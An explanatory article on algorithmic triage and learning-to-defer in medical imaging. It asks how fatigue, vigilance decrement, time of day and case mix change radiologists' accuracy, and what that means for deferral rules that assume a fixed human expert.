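# Fatigue, vigilance and changing human accuracy when an algorithm decides which cases people see

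## What is algorithmic triage, and what does it assume about the human?

In algorithmic triage, an algorithm either sorts cases into those it decides itself and those a person decides, or ranks them for a person to review. Hospitals use it on medical images. Online platforms use it to moderate posts, with software filtering out obvious violations and human moderators screening the rest. Human time is limited, so someone has to choose which cases get it. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats that choice as its own optimisation problem and argues that solving it well depends on estimating how likely the algorithm and the human each are to err on each case.

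Most methods estimate the human's side of that comparison only once. The estimated chance that a radiologist misreads a given X-ray is therefore the same at nine in the morning as at the end of a long shift. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on how much human accuracy changes and why.

### One pile of chest X-rays

A hospital might use software to process each chest X-ray before a radiologist sees it. A classifier estimates the probability that the image is normal, and a deferral rule uses that estimate to assign the report to the software or the radiologist. If the estimate is 99%, the rule may let the software issue the report; at 60%, it passes the image to the radiologist.

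Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested such a system, a commercial product, on 63,083 adult X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. This was a silent trial, so the output did not affect anyone's care. The software classed 12,422 images as normal. If the hospitals had let it report those images without a radiologist, its coverage (the share of cases the AI decides without the human) would have been 20%. It flagged 97% of the abnormal images (its sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 35% of the normal ones (its specificity), so about two thirds of the normal X-rays would still have gone to a radiologist. Experts reviewed the cases where the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed, set aside 412 labelling errors, and found 31 misses that mattered clinically.

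People choose the algorithm's coverage. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one simulation in which researchers set the score threshold in advance so that the software would exclude about half of all examinations.

### Removing cases and reordering them

The word "triage" covers two arrangements that affect the human differently. In the first, some cases never reach a person. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes this for the UK, where the software would report normal images without human input, though clinicians could still ask for a radiologist's review. In the second, a person reads every case and the software only changes the order, which is usually first in, first out. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers devices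 confined to this second role. They notify clinicians of urgent images, and the classification specifies that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) reserves "triage" for sorting and uses "delegation" where no human looks.

Some arrangements fall in between. The news site ecancer reported that in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

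Reordering can affect human accuracy even though a radiologist still reads every image. The FDA lists among the risks that notifications about some patients can delay the reading of other patients' images. If readers get worse as the day goes on, the delayed images will also be read less accurately. A label can also change how people read. In a German mammography programme where radiologists still read every examination, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) found a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for unclassified ones, though some of that gap may reflect easier images.

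### The standard rule

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the correct label, $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $m$ for the expert's answer. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 1 when the case goes to the expert and 0 when the AI decides. The standard loss counts the errors of whoever answered:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Since each case adds its own term, one can find the best rule a case at a time. If the AI keeps the case, its best answer is the most probable label, and it errs with probability $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. If the expert takes it, the probability of error is $1-P(m=y\mid x)$. The smaller of the two wins:

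$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{when}\quad P(m=y\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

So the system should defer when the expert's chance of being right on this image is at least the classifier's highest class probability. If there is a penalty for asking the expert, the expert's chance must exceed that probability by at least the penalty.

Algorithmic triage grew out of rejection learning, in which a model can hand off a case for a fixed penalty, whoever receives it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the error the human would make. For example, a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment would hand off such cases under rejection learning. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar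 and Sontag, 2020) proved the rule above and gave a practical way to learn it, by adding "defer" to the network as one more class and training on triples of image, correct label and expert's answer.

Those triples don't include the time of each decision, so training on them assumes that the human doesn't change. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box"; *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the expert as "a fixed predictor". A fixed expert can still be bad, or good on some patients and bad on others, but their chance of getting a given image right can't depend on when they see it. If it does, a model trained on answers from whole shifts will learn something like the average over the shift. Madras and colleagues also suggest collecting decisions from many people, in which case the model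 averages over people as well as hours.

### Letting the expert change

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the same problem with a time index $t$, which marks the position of a case in the expert's sequence, such as the fortieth image of the day:

$$L^{\mathcal T}(h,r)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x,t))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x,t)\,\mathbb{I}[m_t\neq y]\big]$$

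$$r^*(x,t)=1 \quad\text{when}\quad P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The rule compares the expert with the classifier, and only the expert's side depends on $t$. What an X-ray shows about the patient is the same at any hour, so the classifier's side does not change. The expert's side need not fall steadily. Mou and colleagues imagine a radiologist who fades over the morning and recovers after lunch and a walk.

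An invented example shows how much accuracy triage can lose by relying on an expert's average. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time in the first half of a shift and 81% in the second, for an average of 88%. The AI is either 85% or 92% sure of each case, and it is right as often as its confidence implies. Both kinds of case are equally common in each half.

| Half of shift | Expert right | AI right | Rule using the 88% average | Best choice | Extra errors per 100 such cases |
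|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 85% | defer | defer | 0 |
| First | 95% | 92% | AI decides | defer | 3 |
| Second | 81% | 85% | defer | AI decides | 4 |
| Second | 81% | 92% | AI decides | AI decides | 0 |

The rule that uses the expert's average accuracy wrongly keeps first-half cases on which the AI's confidence is 92%, and wrongly defers second-half cases on which it is 85%. Over the whole shift, this rule makes 10 errors per 100 cases, compared with 8.25 for the time-dependent rule. The two rules make the same decisions when the AI's confidence is below 81% or above 95%. How much a time-dependent rule can gain therefore depends on how many cases fall between those two limits, which are the expert's worst and best accuracy.

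Coverage is 50% under both rules, but the time-dependent rule gives the expert every case in the first half and none in the second. To judge whether that is right, a designer needs to know why the expert's accuracy fell, as well as when. If it fell because of the hour, the rule is right. If it fell because of the cases already read, then doubling the morning's load may bring the decline forward, and the 95% in the table no longer holds. For this reason, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload, while Mou and colleagues' system tracks the expert's recent right and wrong answers.

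### What "less accurate" can mean

A single accuracy figure is ambiguous in a second way, because it does not separate two kinds of change in a reader. The reader can get worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones, which psychologists call a loss of discriminability, or can start to require more or less evidence before calling an image abnormal, which they call a shift in the response criterion.

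The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a common measure of how well a reader separates abnormal images from normal ones. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the reader's criterion moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging (2025), cites a study in which several readers interpreted mammograms with and without AI support. With AI support, their AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, the share of cancers they found rose from 83% to 86%, and the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 79%.

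Another measure of discriminability is $d'$ ("d-prime"), which needs only one sensitivity and one specificity:

$$d'=z(\text{sensitivity})-z(1-\text{specificity})$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching score on a standard normal curve. By this formula the mammogram readers went from about 1.69 to 1.89. Both of their rates improved, which no change of criterion alone could bring about. Now suppose that a reader who starts at the same 83% and 77% merely becomes stricter. Sensitivity might drop to 73% while specificity rises to 86%, and $d'$ is still 1.69. This reader sees as well as before and says "abnormal" less often.

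Under the standard loss, that change can look like an improvement. Where 1% of images are abnormal, the stricter reader's overall accuracy rises from about 77% to 86% because nearly all the cases are normal, even though the reader now misses 27 of every 100 abnormal images, up from 17. A deferral rule trained on accuracy would send this reader more work. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a loss that penalizes a miss more than a false alarm, which would catch the problem. Because overall accuracy can hide a rise in misses, anyone who measures an expert's drift needs to measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

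### Five causes that people confuse

When accuracy does change, writers often attribute it to "fatigue", a reduced capacity or willingness to perform that comes from prior work, lost sleep or the time of day. That definition already includes several causes, and changes unrelated to tiredness can produce the same accuracy curve. The last column below gives a comparison that would come close to isolating each cause.

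| Cause | What varies | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | How long, or for how many cases, a person has worked without a real break | Similar images early and late in a session, with sessions starting at many different hours |
| Sleep loss | Sleep before or during duty | The same reader at the same hour, after a full night and after a night on call |
| Time of day | The body's rhythm of roughly 24 hours | Rested readers one hour into work, at 9 a.m. and at 9 p.m. |
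| Task load | The number of cases assigned in a fixed period | The same hours with 50 cases and with 100 |
| Prevalence | The share of cases that contain what the reader is looking for | The same reader on two lists with different shares of abnormal images |

Such clean comparisons are rare in ordinary work. A radiologist near the end of a night on call has been reading for hours, has slept badly, is awake when the body expects sleep, and may have had a heavy list. Shift length combines several of these causes, since a longer shift means more time on task, later hours and often less sleep. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) argues that blaming trainee doctors' fatigue on hours alone overlooks workload, disrupted body rhythms and individual tolerance of sleep loss, and that shorter hours can leave them more tired if they have to do the same work in less time.

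Unlike the other factors, prevalence can affect a reader's accuracy even when the reader isn't tired. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, note that radiologists find a smaller share of the abnormalities in test sets where abnormalities are rarer, possibly because they expect each new case to be normal.

Measured accuracy can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if the reader performs just as well. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of easy images and 75% of hard ones throughout the day. If 90% of the morning's images are easy but only half of the afternoon's are, measured accuracy falls from 93% to 85%. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a well-known example from outside radiology. A UK analysis showing more deaths among patients admitted to hospital at weekends became an argument for seven-day working, although a driving factor was that weekend patients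 were more severely ill. The static deferral rule already handles a changing mix as long as the image reveals how hard it is. The time-dependent version helps only if the expert's chance of being right on the same image changes over time.

Triage can itself produce such a pattern. A worklist that puts suspected abnormalities first leaves mostly normal images for the end, so prevalence falls during the session, and any rise in misses late in the list will look like tiredness. Software that removes the easy normal images has a different effect. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expected it to leave radiologists with harder cases, which might tire them more, but also with a higher prevalence, which should help them find abnormalities. In Storey and colleagues' data, about 47% of all X-rays were abnormal, compared with 57% of those the software would have passed on. A hospital that compares its radiologists'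 error rates before and after installing such software is therefore comparing their work on different mixes of cases.

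## Why does performance fall during long, monotonous work?

Much of what psychologists know about time on task comes from experiments in which people watch for rare signals. These experiments grew out of a commission that Norman Mackworth took on in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He found that people miss more signals the longer they watch, a decline in performance that psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

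Mackworth's Clock Test simulated the radar operator's job in the laboratory. A six-inch pointer moved one step a second around a blank white face. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and the observer had to report each skip. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev reports that some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Observers missed far more skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed at that lower level for as long as they kept watching. Those who took the break recovered fully.

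Some of Mackworth's observers received a single telephone message, an hour into a two-hour watch, encouraging them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply, which suggests that they had not lost the ability to see the skips.

### How soon, and how much

Many early researchers averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes at a time, so their experiments could not show exactly when the decline began. Teichner (1972) complained in *Predicting Human Performance III* that this averaging hides the part of the curve where performance changes fastest. McCarley and Yamani (2020) report in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* that the decline sometimes starts within five minutes. Most studies find that performance drops steeply at first and then levels off. However, Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow this group curve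 closely, so a deferral rule based on it could easily be wrong for a particular radiologist.

The size of the decline depends heavily on the task. Teichner pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. For signals that stay in one place, such as a light that gets brighter, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, and he attributed this to tired eyes as well as failing attention.

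Performance also depends on memory and on the event rate, which is the number of signals and non-signals per minute. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes an experiment by Raja Parasuraman that varied both. Listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Detections and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but discriminability, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell only when listeners had to rely on memory at the fast rate.

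Later evidence complicated that result. See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of discriminability in most of them, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. For physical signals that people had to compare with memory, the effect was 0.38 at low event rates and 0.72 at high ones. But for physical signals that needed no memory, the effect at low event rates was 0.91, though only seven conditions fell in that group. Performance usually declines more when targets are hard to see, yet in some experiments making the targets more varied, and so harder, improved performance.

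### Three ways to miss a signal

An observer who detects fewer signals may have lost discriminability or adopted a stricter criterion. They may also have stopped attending (a lapse), perhaps because they were daydreaming, distracted or briefly asleep. Any response during a lapse is unrelated to what is on the screen.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how much each contributes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Swets concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline. In studies that found a significant fall in discriminability ($d'$), the fall was about 20%. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that such falls were more common than Swets had thought.

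However, $d'$ can fall even if an observer sees just as well when they are paying attention. Suppose an observer reports 90% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of non-signals, which gives a $d'$ of 2.93. If they stop paying attention on a tenth of trials and don't respond to any of those, they will report 81% of signals and 4.5% of non-signals, and their $d'$ will fall to 2.57.

A stricter criterion can also make discriminability appear to fall when false alarms are rare. It should reduce both hits and false alarms, but if an observer already makes almost no false alarms, only hits can fall noticeably, which lowers calculated discriminability. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, the non-targets were all words for everyday objects. The other group also saw words for animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms.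 When the researchers compared only targets and these lures, the criterion still became stricter but discriminability did not fall.

Thomson's group concluded that there was little evidence for a true loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the group's theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's group left out much of the older literature, and think it would be wrong to rule out a real loss in every task. They also accept that lapses and rare false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not.

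### What the psychometric curves show

Hits and false alarms give only two numbers per observer, which is too few to separate discriminability, criterion and lapses. McCarley and Yamani's solution was to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people say "yes" at each strength. The result is an S-shaped psychometric curve. In one version of the model, from Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, the chance of a "yes" to a stimulus of strength $s$ is

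$$P(\text{yes}\mid s)=(1-\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-c}{\sigma}\right)+\lambda g$$

Here $c$ is the criterion, $\sigma$ is the noise in the observer's judgement, $\lambda$ is the chance of a lapse and $g$ is the chance of guessing "yes" during one. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Each kind of change alters the curve differently:

| Change in the observer | Effect on the curve | Signals the observer misses more often |
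|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion ($c$ rises) | Shifts towards stronger signals | Mostly borderline ones |
| Lower discriminability ($\sigma$ rises) | Becomes less steep | Mostly fairly weak ones |
| More lapses ($\lambda$ rises) | Top of the curve drops | All, including obvious ones |
| Fewer "yes" guesses ($g$ falls) | Top and bottom both drop | All, but only during lapses |

The last column matters for triage. If a tired reader has become worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, a deferral rule might keep sending them the clear cases and hold back the difficult ones. That won't help with lapses, because a reader who has stopped attending can miss even an obvious abnormality.

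McCarley and Yamani gave 99 young adults a 20-minute task in which they repeatedly judged whether the gap between two dots was wider than a set value. One person sees too few signals in a few minutes to give a reliable psychometric curve, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across people to compare the first four minutes with the last four. The published article, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), reported a stricter criterion, lower discriminability and more lapses in the last four minutes.

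Only two of those have held up well. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran a similar task online with 102 people and then 192. They found decisive evidence that the criterion became stricter, that lapses became more frequent and that people guessed "yes" less often. On discriminability the evidence was not strong either way. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the same kind of analysis to existing data from 553 people doing a different task, and an apparent loss of discriminability gave way to lapses. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to criterion and lapses. ("Sensitivity" in that title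 is the vigilance researchers' word for discriminability.)

*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports the largest new experiment, which was designed to induce a loss of discriminability. In it, 356 people judged dot pairs hidden in moving visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 a minute. The results were decisive evidence against any loss. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss, and traced that loss to a badly specified model.

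These are all simple visual tasks, and a radiologist's work involves more judgement. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's monitoring task is somewhat closer. For 12 minutes, 180 people judged whether sets of four three-digit numbers indicated normal or malicious activity on a computer network. A fifth of the sets indicated malicious activity. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse. But they also got better at estimating the numbers, and their detection rate barely changed. By the formula above, the changes in lapses would only have lowered the highest possible detection rate from about 98.5% to 97%.

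### Tired, bored or unwilling?

The oldest current explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. In its favour, some experiments find a steeper decline on harder tasks, and sleep loss makes the decline worse. Nobody has established what the resource is. Glucose was a popular candidate, but in *The Effects of Mental Fatigue on Effort Allocation*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) cite conflicting evidence on whether demanding mental work lowers blood glucose.

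Underload theories claim instead that watching for rare signals is too dull to hold attention. People's minds wander, and they report more mind-wandering as a task goes on. These theories predict that performance will decline less on a more engaging task, and some experiments support this prediction too. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which performance declined at low and high mental load but not at a level in between. That result would reconcile the overload and underload theories, but another experiment failed to reproduce it.

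A third view is that people remain able to concentrate but become less willing to. Concentrating comes to feel less worthwhile than whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, so they put in less effort. If so, offering them money late in the session should restore their performance, whereas it should not if they have run out of some resource, as the depletion view holds.

On the whole it does. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which money and other incentives restored tired people to their earlier performance, or close to it. Mackworth's telephone message fits this as well. So does *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, in which people did an 18-minute task with or without regular feedback on how they were doing. Without feedback, discriminability fell by 1.09 standardised units, and with it by 0.40. (Feedback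 might also teach people to do the task better, so this is weaker evidence about motivation than a cash reward would be.)

Depletion theories could still explain why rewards improve performance. Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards can improve performance only briefly, and describe a proposal that the brain keeps a reserve of energy which it releases when the stakes are high enough. Such a reserve could explain almost any short recovery, so a better test would be whether incentives keep working for hours. Simple versions of depletion theory also have difficulty explaining the effect of age. Robison and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, found that older adults sustained their attention longer than younger ones, although many abilities that support attention decline with age.

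No single theory explains all of this, and several of these processes may well operate at once. The evidence from rewards is evidence against using the number of cases someone has read to measure how much capacity they have left, since the same person can do better or worse after the same number of cases depending on what is at stake.

### From the laboratory to work

Most vigilance experiments give volunteers a pointless task for half an hour, with no consequences for failure. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in performance largely results from this arrangement, in which someone else imposes the task. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers supervising automated cars and people doing surveillance or military monitoring also become worse at noticing critical events.

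Ambulance work is far from monotonous, so it is a useful test of whether performance changes over a shift for other reasons. *The Distributional Impact of Fatigue on Performance* (2023) used ten years of London Ambulance Service records, covering 368,634 paramedic teams, and measured fatigue by how many jobs a crew had already completed that shift. Over a normal shift, the average time to get a patient to hospital rose by 5%, but the variance of service times rose by 39%, which is about an 18% increase in standard deviation. Both unusually fast and unusually slow jobs became more common. Most of the change came from what crews did at the scene rather than from their driving, and neither experience nor a less busy system reduced it much.

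The study measured time, so it doesn't show whether paramedics made more mistakes, and the slower jobs may have been the more careful ones. A manager who looked only at the 5% average might also have concluded that crews hardly tire.

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known field study of tired decision-makers, has a more serious problem. It examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people took this as proof that mental fatigue makes judges fall back on refusal as the safe answer.

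Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected the same year that the cases did not come in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they lose more often whichever judge hears their case. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. That helps, but they could not rule out other differences between early and late cases. The study also had no independent record of which prisoners should have gone free, so even a real change in the judges would show only that they became stricter, not that they made more mistakes.

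This is less of a problem on a telephone advice line, where callers decide when to ring and nobody can schedule the weaker cases for the end of a session. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on Sweden's national line, who advise callers on how urgently they need care, and found no evidence of decision fatigue. A null result from one service doesn't show that clinicians never tire, but it is reason to doubt that an effect as large as the one reported for judges is common in medical work.

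### Watching for a signal and reading an image

Lapses of attention should do less harm in reading X-rays than in Mackworth's task, because a radiologist whose mind wanders can look at the image again. The pointer's skip is over in a moment, so an observer who daydreams through it has missed it for good. Donald Broadbent, one of the first to apply signal detection theory to vigilance, reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that people do not detect fewer signals over time if the signals stay in view. Control over the pace also helps, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, who cite a mammography study that found no loss of discriminability over time.

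Reading an image is harder than watching a clock in other respects. Teichner deliberately left out studies in which people had to search a wide area, because his observers knew where to look but not when the signal would come. A radiologist knows when to look but has to search the image for any abnormality. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes three ways this search can fail. The reader may never look at the abnormality, may glance at it too briefly to recognise it, or may study it and wrongly dismiss it. Eye-tracking studies of flat images traditionally found the three about equally common.

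A radiologist also has to decide when to stop looking at each image, a decision Mackworth's observers didn't have to make when watching the clock. A radiologist who is losing concentration can compensate by taking longer over each image, so accuracy may hold up while the worklist grows. If the worklist is already long, they may instead close images sooner and lose much of the protection that a still image gives them.

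## Do radiologists become less accurate later in the day or shift?

In most tests, radiologists read images slightly less accurately after a day's work than before it, and clearly less accurately after a night on duty. Many hospital records show the same pattern, though the extra errors are few and some hospitals record fewer errors at night. In mammography screening, however, readers raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on, and they find about as many cancers or slightly fewer.

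### Before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 40 readers before and after a day of clinical work. Half were residents, who are still in training, and half were attending radiologists, who have finished it. Each time, the readers judged 60 bone examinations, half of which showed a fracture. Their average AUC, which measures how well readers separate abnormal images from normal ones, fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

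After work the readers also reported more fatigue and eye strain, and their eyes focused less accurately. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out that the researchers never checked whether the readers with the most fatigue or strain also lost the most accuracy. The study therefore doesn't show that the readers missed fractures because they saw them less sharply.

A CT scan, unlike a bone X-ray, is a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012), 22 attending radiologists and 22 residents looked for small lumps in the lung, again before and after a day's work. The computer scrolled through 100 scans at a preset speed. Accuracy fell overall, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the residents accounted for the drop, going from 79% to 75%, while the attending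 radiologists did not get significantly worse. Eye strain increased in this study too, as measured by dark vergence, which is how far the eyes turn inwards when they have nothing to look at.

The same readers also searched ten scans at their own pace and took no longer after work than before. The researchers suggest that controlling the display may protect readers from some effects of fatigue. That would fit the vigilance experiments, in which people did better when they set the pace, but this part of the study measured time, not accuracy.

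The same group found no effect in a third study. Twenty radiologists who had worked for eight hours read CT scans of patients with multiple injuries, and the researchers compared them with 20 rested radiologists from earlier studies. For major fractures, the AUC was 0.945 in the tired group and 0.944 in the rested one. Comparing different people is a weaker design than testing the same people twice, and major fractures may be too obvious for tiredness to matter. The three studies suggest that an ordinary working day lowers accuracy by a few points at most, and that trainees may lose more than experienced readers.

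### After a night on duty

A night shift has a larger effect. Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which showed a fracture. Each radiologist did this twice, once at 8 a.m. after a nine-hour night shift and once at 4 p.m. near the end of a normal day. The average AUC was 0.926 in the afternoon and 0.806 after the night shift, and 11 of the 12 scored lower after the night shift. Since the radiologists had also worked for eight hours before the afternoon session, most of this difference probably comes from lost sleep and the body clock rather than hours worked.

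Across all 12 radiologists, fractures found fell from 124 to 108 out of 180 (sensitivity fell from 69% to 60%), and false alarms rose from 4 to 7 out of 60 (specificity fell from 93% to 88%). Since both sensitivity and specificity fell, the night shift seems to have reduced the radiologists' discriminability and not just shifted their criterion.

These readers were less accurate when tired, even though they spent longer on each image (an average of 35.9 seconds, up from 24.8). They took 14.9 seconds instead of 11.1 to first look at the fracture, and their gaze rested on the fractures they missed for 0.55 seconds instead of 0.69. The residents slowed down more than the faculty, and their AUC fell further (from 0.903 to 0.765, compared with 0.957 to 0.863 for the faculty).

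Readers in a busy department may not be able to slow down this much. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Burling and colleagues in which radiologists near the end of a working day read their last five CT scans of the colon 29% faster than their first five. Hanna and colleagues suggest that their own readers slowed down instead because sleepiness slows readers while the end of a day makes them impatient, or because the volunteers took more care when they knew they were being watched.

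### Errors by hour of the shift

Hospital records cover far more cases than any reading test, but they rarely include independent confirmation of the correct diagnosis. Most studies of these records count discrepancies, cases where a second radiologist disagrees with the first report. Researchers call a discrepancy major if it could affect the patient's care.

Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 reports by ten residents working more than ten hours at a stretch. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, the rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours of the shift and 1% before that. According to *Errors in Radiology*, a 2024 review, the last two hours of these 12-hour night shifts contained 29% of all errors. The figures agree if residents read the same number of cases each hour, since doubling the error rate for the last two hours would put 4 of every 14 errors, or 29%,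 in those hours.

A much larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, also found more major discrepancies later in shifts and on longer shifts. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) describes research in which radiologists' errors occurred 8.97 hours into the shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. The average is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on when in the shift radiologists read most of their cases.

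Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) used a different measure, the similarity between a resident's preliminary report and the final version. Similarity fell as the shift went on, according to the summary in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A computer can compare the texts, so this method can cover huge numbers of reports with little effort. But similarity also falls when a supervisor rewrites a clumsy sentence, so a less similar report isn't necessarily less accurate.

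### Day shifts and night shifts

Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020), in *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, studied radiology fellows, who have finished their general training and are specialising. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Night Shift CT Interpretation Errors More Common*, their error rate on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis was 2% by day and 3% in the evening and overnight, and 69% of the fellows made more errors at night.

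Errors also increased within shifts. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) reports that the error rate on night shifts rose from 2.5% in the first half to 3.7% in the second. On day shifts it rose from 1.1% to 2.6%, although this difference was not statistically significant. The rate late in the day shift was about the same as early in the night shift, which suggests that hours worked mattered as well as the time of day.

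Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found a similar relative difference for some scans but a far smaller absolute one. According to Aquino and colleagues' summary, the rate of major discrepancies for MRI and for CT scans of blood vessels was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight rate was about 50% higher than the daytime rate, but this is a difference of eight major discrepancies per 10,000 scans. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rate was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, a difference of one per 10,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping the more advanced scans for daytime where possible.

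These rates are probably far below the true error rates. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an estimate that radiologists err on 3% to 5% of examinations in everyday work. Specialists in brain imaging who reread scans reported by general radiologists found major discrepancies in 13% of them. If a hospital catches the same small share of its errors at every hour, the true gap between day and night could be many times larger than the recorded one.

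### Why some hospitals find fewer errors at night

That condition may not hold. Wu and colleagues studied an emergency department in a Shanghai hospital, where senior radiologists check every report that a junior writes. Over 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts, the seniors made clinically meaningful corrections to 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports. The difference was not significant, but it is the opposite of what fatigue would be expected to cause. Corrections also became less common as shifts went on, falling from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night.

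The juniors may have improved as they settled in, and they had at least 24 hours of rest before each night shift. Their caseload also fell from 30.1 reports an hour in the first half of the night to 10.3 in the second, so they had about three times as long for each report. Wu and colleagues also mention that there are fewer interruptions at night.

But the seniors may have been getting tired too. Suppose a junior makes errors in 30 of every 100 reports all night, and the senior catches 24 of them early in the night but only 19 near the end. The recorded correction rate falls from 24% to 19%, although the junior is no more accurate and more errors reach patients. Wu and colleagues cannot rule this out. A hospital that trains a deferral rule on its own corrections would have the same problem, because the rule would count reports with errors that a tired reviewer missed as correct, and so overestimate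 the reader's accuracy.

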